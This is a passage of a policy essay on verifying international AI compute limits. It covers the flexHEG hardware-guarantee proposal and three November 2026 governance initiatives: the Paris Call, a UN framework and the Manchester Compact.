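Washington would find generous terms easier to accept if it could check that allies were keeping to the limits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposal to build the checking into AI chips. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would add a small "guarantee processor" to the device. It would monitor the AI chip and let outsiders verify claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. A secure enclosure would protect both, and the device would disable itself if someone tampered with it.

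Suppose an ally agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The guarantee processors could record how much computation each chip did and which chips worked together, and sign the records cryptographically. An inspector could then add up the records from a data centre and confirm that no training run exceeded the limit, without seeing the models or the training data. In a stricter version, the processors would stop a run when it reached the limit.

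The states involved would have to trust the processors, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security would be good enough. Chip companies rush products to market and usually prepare for attackers weaker than a foreign government. A rival might also fear a hidden flaw in a design it did not make. Two blocs that distrust each other could therefore each supply a processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors gave different answers. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude.

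Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest randomly assigning chips to testing sites and customers, so that a saboteur could not predict where a tampered batch would go. About one finished device in a thousand would undergo extensive tests. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

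The technology was immature when Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025. Some parts existed, including open-source designs for security chips, but nobody had a complete system that rival states could rely on. Aarne and Petrie expected the first versions to be improvised. They thought governments could expand a basic system fairly quickly but would need longer to reach very high assurance. Governments would also have to register and monitor the powerful chips already in use without such protection.

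If American data centres carried the same devices, allies could check whether the United States was keeping to any limits it had accepted, under this president or the next. But the devices could not make Washington supply a model, and they might make it easier for Washington to cut allies off. If an American authority had to renew the chips' licences regularly, Washington could disable even chips already delivered. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict another's chips.

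Finke mentions a more even-handed arrangement, in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and each can halt the others by withholding its keys. This would constrain Washington more firmly than any treaty, so Washington would probably refuse it.

### Agreements that rest less on Washington

An ally could also promise restraint to a wider group of states. In November 2026 France, the United Nations and Britain each launched an initiative that might become the basis for such a promise, though none of these initiatives involves forgoing frontier AI.

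| Initiative | Main commitments proposed | What a participating state might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November | Outside testing where appropriate, shutdown mechanisms, alerts about serious incidents | Earlier warning of dangerous failures |
| UN framework, 23 November | Common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to assess risks, independent oversight | Shared evidence and perhaps a basic supply of computing power |
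| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks, AI used for public good | British help with testing models |

President Emmanuel Macron's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) after he called for independent assessments, faster alerts and accountable developers, as described in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The United States and China did not sign. The companies' signatures are useful because the companies control the models, but Anthropic would still have to obey another American export order.

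At a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. The pools were meant mainly for poorer countries and would hardly compensate South Korea for closing a frontier programme. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted every country to be able to build AI on its own terms, which is hard to reconcile with asking some countries to forgo frontier AI.

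The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A body that verified risks could also give allies evidence from a source other than Washington. American support looks doubtful, since the administration has rejected centralised international control. In September Trump had AI executives sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes.

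Britain has the most practical help to offer. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to agree a Manchester Compact during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. An ally with few specialists could use it to learn whether a danger Washington cited was real, which might have been valuable in June. But the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release, so it cannot promise others that it will examine every new American model.

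The compact so far has no binding limits to enforce. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Other states may ask why they should accept rules that Britain has not yet imposed on its own developers.

None of the three could replace American military protection, because their plans deal with testing, information and computing power and include no promise to defend a member. The UN was supposed to provide collective security, but Reiter notes that the veto held by the Security Council's five permanent members has often led to deadlock. France's "forward deterrence" comes closer to a substitute. Macron is behind both that policy and the Paris Call, but he has not offered nuclear protection in return for limits on AI.

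A wider agreement might instead reduce the need to trade restraint for protection. If the United States, China and the other leading developers accepted the same limits, an ally might join because it feared the technology or wanted its competitors to stop too. It would still worry about American protection, but it would not have accepted the limits in exchange for it.
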